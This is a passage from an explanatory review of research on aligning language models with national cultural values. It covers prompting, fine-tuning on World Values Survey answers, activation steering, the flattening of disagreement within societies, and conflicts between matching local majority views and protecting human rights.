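Asking for a forecast worked best for every model except Claude, for which all three ways of mentioning the country worked about equally well. For GPT-5.4, asking for a forecast cut the average distance by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Even a perfect forecast would leave some distance, because the model gave a single answer to each question and people within a real population disagree. Gemini's result is less complete than the others because it gave a usable answer to only 79% of the forecasting prompts.

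A forecast mainly tests what a model knows about Jordanians. The prompt "I am from Jordan" is closest to ordinary use, since a user might mention this while asking for advice, but it changed the match very little. Wedgwood and colleagues point out that it isn't obvious what a model should do in that case. A user who mentions a country hasn't asked for the opinions of its average citizen.

The prompts worked best for countries that differ from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. Jordan, Egypt, India and China were among the countries with the largest gains, and questions about religion improved most. Models did worse on questions about trust in institutions. GPT-5.4 predicted much more trust among Indians than the survey found, and did not predict the unusually high trust among Chinese respondents. For Britain, Canada and the United States, forecasting prompts changed many of Qwen's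 answers but made their overall match with the survey slightly worse.

Models built for a particular language did no better. When asked for a forecast, Jais, which was designed for Arabic, gave answers slightly further from those of Arab respondents, while all four general models gave closer ones.

The study measured only survey answers, so we don't know whether any of these prompts would change a model's advice. *Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* (2026) also notes that prompting depends on what a model has already learned about a culture, and works less well for cultures the model represents poorly. This limitation is the main reason to try fine-tuning.

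### Fine-tuning on 50 survey questions

In *CultureLLM*, Li, Sitaram and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for nine cultures, which they defined by language. For Arabic, they averaged the survey answers from Jordan and Iraq.

1. Choose 50 questions from the World Values Survey and pair each one with the culture's typical answer.
2. Have GPT-4 reword each question, swap some of the words for synonyms, and discard any version whose meaning has changed too much. With the researchers' settings, this gives ten new versions of each question.
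3. Fine-tune the model on the original and reworded questions, keeping the same answer for every version.

The method costs only about $6 per model, but the rewording is imperfect. One question asks whether making one's parents proud has been a main goal in life, and a version the researchers give as equivalent is about bringing "vanity" to one's parents.

Li and colleagues then tested the models on tasks unlike a survey, such as detecting hate speech, offensive language and biased statements in 59 collections of text in the nine languages. The models' average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 8.1% higher than the original GPT-3.5's.

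This is a broader test than most cultural fine-tuning gets, but a model could get better at detecting offensive messages in Arabic without giving advice that reflects Arab values. The cultural content of the training also may not have caused the average improvement, because practice at giving short, definite answers might help with any classification task. One could check this by training a model on Korean answers and seeing whether it improves as much on the Arabic texts.

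*Mind the Gap in Cultural Alignment* questions how far such training carries over. It notes that most generated training data imitates general cultural knowledge, which leaves a gap when people use the model for a practical task.

### Fine-tuning for the groups a model matches worst

*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* tested a more targeted method on a question left out of the training, which asks people to rate how important God is in their lives from 1 to 10. The researchers defined 63 groups by country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. They had each model answer 100 times as a member of each group and compared the results with real survey answers.

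They then fine-tuned two models, each on the five groups it had matched worst. The training data consisted of those groups' most common answers to 200 or more questions unrelated to religion. Training took less than 15 minutes per model.

For Bielik, a Polish model with 11 billion parameters, the five groups were all American, and the average distance from their real answers fell by about 17%, from 0.342 to 0.284. For Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, the five groups were all Chinese. The model's match with four of them got worse, and its match with the fifth hardly changed.

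Training Bielik on Americans' views on politics and family life also changed its answers for other countries, so its answers on religion may not reflect something it learned about Americans. Its distance from the Chinese groups grew by an average of 50%, because it now gave higher answers on the scale, while 52% of Chinese respondents had chosen 1. After the training, the five groups it matched worst were all Chinese.

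If a model had learned about Americans in particular, its Chinese answers should not have changed. Qwen's answers also seem to have moved up the scale, although its training data came from the much less religious Chinese groups. Both models may simply have learned to choose higher numbers, which would bring their answers closer to those of religious Americans and further from those of secular Chinese people. The researchers conclude that the training moved the bias from one culture to another instead of removing it. They tested only one question, so the results might differ on other topics.

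### Training on differences between groups

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, tried to avoid treating a country as a single group. Their method compares people who differ in only one respect: gender, education, marital status, or whether they live in a town or the countryside.

In an invented example, 60% of married, college-educated men in Indian cities agree with a statement, compared with 40% of similar men in villages. The method trains the model to reproduce this 20-percentage-point gap. A model could match the gap with the wrong percentages, such as 90% and 70%, so the training also rewards it for making each group's most common answer more probable.

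The researchers tested ACE-Align mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, in 14 countries. Scores compare the full distribution of answers, with 100 as a perfect match. The average score rose from 81.3 to 85.9 when the prompt gave a person's country and one other characteristic, and from 80.6 to 85.4 when it gave all four characteristics. The gap between richer and poorer countries also shrank, from 3.4 points to 1.1 on the World Values Survey. In Ethiopia, however, a standard reinforcement learning method scored 85.5, compared with 79.3 for ACE-Align.

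For 11 of the countries, Luo and colleagues trained the model on the World Values Survey and tested it on the International Social Survey Programme. The second survey had no comparable data for Egypt, Ethiopia and Nigeria, so for those countries they tested it on World Values Survey questions left out of training. Success on a second survey is better evidence than success on one question about God. But the model was still choosing survey answers for an imaginary person, so the results don't show whether a Nigerian user would get more suitable advice.

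### Training on Sri Lankan values

In *LKValues*, Muthugala, Supryadi and colleagues (2026) tested models on a different task from the one used in training. They surveyed 205 volunteers in Sri Lanka about 51 values and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed, including hospitality, modesty and multiculturalism. They used GPT-5 mini to turn local news stories into about 150,000 short examples, each explaining how a situation supported one of these values. They machine-translated the examples into Sinhala and trained three models on most of them, along with 50,000 general instructions in Sinhala.

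The test had 1,000 items in English and Sinhala. In each one, a model had to decide which of two statements was justifiable, or whether both or neither were. The table shows the models' accuracy before and after training. Some of their answers were invalid, for example because they didn't use one of the four labels. The last column shows accuracy among valid answers only, calculated by dividing each accuracy by the share of valid answers. This assumes that invalid answers were counted as wrong.

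| Model and type of training | Accuracy | Accuracy among valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, all weights | 61.0% → 86.3% | 74.6% → 86.3% |
| Qwen3.5 4B, LoRA (added weights only) | 61.0% → 79.0% | 74.6% → 79.5% |
| Qwen3.5 9B, LoRA | 64.5% → 73.6% | 74.8% → 74.5% |
| Aya Expanse 8B, LoRA | 73.4% → 56.9% | 73.5% → 57.0% |

Fewer invalid answers accounted for about half of the smaller Qwen model's largest improvement and all of the larger one's. After training, Aya did much worse on this test but was the best at writing English explanations like those in the training data. It had apparently learned to write about Sri Lankan values but not to use them in a judgment. The researchers think Aya may need different training settings.

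It is also unclear how much of the remaining improvement has to do with Sri Lankan values. The general Sinhala instructions may have helped, but the study didn't test a model trained on those alone. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, scored 95.3% without any of this training. Muthugala and colleagues acknowledge that many of the 40 values overlap with ones people hold around the world. Scores may therefore depend more on good Sinhala and ordinary moral judgment than on anything specific to Sri Lanka.

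### Steering a model's internal state

*Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (June 2026) tested activation steering on cultural values. The researchers had a Gemini model turn survey topics into short dilemmas with two options. In one, a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones, and the options are to support or oppose the plan. They kept 600 dilemmas, using half to develop the method and half to test it.

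1. They gave a model a dilemma followed by the more secular option and recorded its internal state. They did the same with the more traditional option.
2. They subtracted the second state from the first and averaged the differences over many dilemmas. This gave a direction that represents secular values.
3. They added a multiple of this direction to the model's state while it worked on a new dilemma, and measured how the probabilities of the two options changed. A negative multiple moved the model towards traditional values.

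new state = old state + strength × direction

They used the same method to find a direction for the other axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, which runs from survival to self-expression. They then steered three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, towards the values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. On average, combining steering with a prompt describing the country's typical survey answers brought each model closer to the countries' real positions than either steering or prompting did alone.

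However, steering a model along one axis also moved it along the other. The researchers measured this side effect as follows:

side effect = movement along the other axis ÷ movement along the intended axis

A value of 0 would mean that steering changed only the intended axis. With steering alone, the averages were 0.72 for Llama, 0.77 for Gemma and 0.81 for Qwen. Pushing Llama one unit towards secular values, for example, would typically also move it about 0.72 units along the axis from survival to self-expression. Adding the prompt lowered Llama's average to 0.53 but made less difference to the others.

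People's positions on the two axes are also correlated across countries (0.474), so the models may have picked up a real pattern. The link is still a problem for a developer who wants a model to show more respect for religion without becoming less tolerant. The survival end of the map includes the view that homosexuality is never justifiable. If the side effect follows the human pattern, steering a model towards tradition would also make it less accepting of gay people.

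The models also lost some general ability. With steering and the prompt together, Gemma's accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.6%, Qwen's from 73.4% to 70.0%, and Llama's from 58.5% to 57.5%.

The test dilemmas were new to the models but had the same format as the ones used to derive the steering directions. The results show that steering carries over to new situations, but they don't cover free-form advice or stories. The dilemmas are also an imperfect substitute for the survey. When 65 Vietnamese people answered both, their survey answers were significantly related to their choices on only six of the ten topics.

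### A closer match with less disagreement

Suppose half of a society answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. A model that always answers 3 matches the average, but nobody in that society chose 3.

Some measures of cultural alignment don't penalise this. Zhang, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Aligned but Flattened*, compare a model's answers with those of individual respondents. For questions with ordered options, the score is:

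score = 1 − difference between the two answers ÷ (number of options − 1)

In the divided society, the model that always answers 3 is two steps away from everyone, so it scores 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. A model that answers 1 or 5 at random, each half the time, reproduces the society's division perfectly. It also averages 0.5, because each answer matches half of the people and is as far as possible from the rest.

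If a fifth of the people moved to the middle, leaving 40% at each end, the model that always answers 3 would score 0.6, while a model that drew its answers at random from the society's real distribution would average 0.52. Training a model to score highly could therefore teach it to ignore disagreement.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned six small open models on survey answers from 14 countries. Alignment improved in every model, by 1.7 to 11.9 points out of 100, but the models used fewer of the available answers. People chose an average of 3.61 different options per question. The models chose between 2.06 and 2.66 before training, and between 1.06 and 1.71 after.

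The study's main measure of diversity compares imaginary people from different countries, so it mostly measures the loss of differences between countries. The number of options is better evidence about disagreement within a country, because a model that gives nearly everyone the same answer can't reproduce much of that disagreement.

The models often settled on the most popular answer, but not always. When asked how much they trusted people of another nationality, 53.8% of people chose "trust somewhat", but nearly all the fine-tuned models chose "do not trust very much" every time. The researchers suggest that this answer is a safe compromise because it is close to most people's views. That can't be the whole explanation, because always choosing "trust somewhat" would have been closer to people's answers on average.

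The loss can be worse for particular groups. A Qwen model's overall alignment score rose, but its score for one description of a Nigerian fell from 51.5 to 37.6.

Whether such training appears to help can depend on the measure. Luo and colleagues trained Llama only on each group's most common answer, as a simplified version of CultureLLM would. Because they compared whole distributions of answers, the average score fell slightly, from 81.3 for the untrained model to 80.3. Adding the differences between groups to the training raised the score above the untrained model's. Flattening may therefore be avoidable. Zhang and colleagues tested only one type of fine-tuning and didn't try to prevent it.

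### Matching a culture or reducing bias?

The World Values Survey includes a question on whether men should have more right to a job than women when jobs are scarce. CultureLLM's training data includes a similar question about whether men make better political leaders than women. The Arabic model learns to answer "Strongly agree" and the English one learns to disagree. On such questions, matching the majority more closely can mean having a stronger explicit bias against women.

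Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, looked for this conflict in five models' answers to the survey. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic.) Three of the five models (GPT-4, Qwen and BLOOM) also judged whether each answer violated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights or a regional charter from Southeast Asia, the Arab world or Africa, so they were partly judging their own answers. BLOOM and Qwen, whose answers were less Western, were 2% to 4% more likely to give answers that violated human rights, especially on gender and equality. For example, some models agreed that "a husband should always know where his wife is".

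That difference is small, and the models differed in size, age and training. BLOOM might have agreed with more sexist statements because it was weaker and had less post-training, rather than because it represented other cultures better. A stronger test would take one model, bring it closer to a particular culture, and check whether its answers about women changed.

Supporters of matching still have a good argument, because the output of an unadapted model also reflects values, drawn disproportionately from English text. Muthugala and colleagues argue that such models mishandle local values in countries like Sri Lanka, and Li and colleagues warn that favouring one culture can offend people from others. Leaving the default in place also favours one side, as it does in the dispute over "chairman" and "chairperson".

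Most of what a survey measures has little to do with discrimination. Only 11 of the 101 questions in Wedgwood and colleagues' test fall under gender, equality and social inclusion, although questions on morality or migration can raise similar issues. A developer could try to match a country's views on work, family duty or religion and leave prejudice out, but the side effects of steering suggest this may be hard to do precisely.

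Matching also favours the majority. Muthugala and colleagues kept only values that more than half of their volunteers endorsed, and their first training dataset covers Sinhala and English but not Tamil, the language of a large minority. The adapted model might therefore represent Sri Lankans who speak Tamil or disagree with the majority no better than the original did.

Zhou and colleagues favour combining broader cultural representation with protection for human rights. Constitutional AI, which trains a model to follow written principles, is one way to set limits, though they expect it to solve only part of the problem. These limits don't have to be purely Western, since there are Arab, African and Southeast Asian human rights charters. But someone still has to decide how a general principle applies to a particular answer, and people who accept the same charter may disagree.

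A model with fixed limits can still describe what people think. It can report that most people in a survey said men should get scarce jobs first, and still ignore sex when it ranks applicants. Wedgwood and colleagues' results suggest this separation is practical for some models, because GPT-5.4 and Gemini matched a country's answers best when they had to predict those answers rather than adopt them.

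Other researchers want a model to present several views. Muthugala and colleagues describe Modular Pluralism, a method by Feng and colleagues that combines models representing different communities, without assuming that everyone shares one average set of values. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* describes OpinionGPT, by Haller, Aynetdinov and Akbik, which lets users choose among 11 perspectives based on traits such as age, gender, politics and region. OpinionGPT is meant to make each bias visible instead of suppressing it.

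In the society divided between 1 and 5, presenting both positions would be more accurate than answering 3, and it would show users that people in their own country disagree. But always including the view that men deserve jobs more than women may make that view seem more acceptable, and leaving it out means applying a fixed limit after all. Presenting several views is also of little use when an employer asks for a ranking of job applicants, because the model has to produce one list, and each applicant's sex will either affect it or not.
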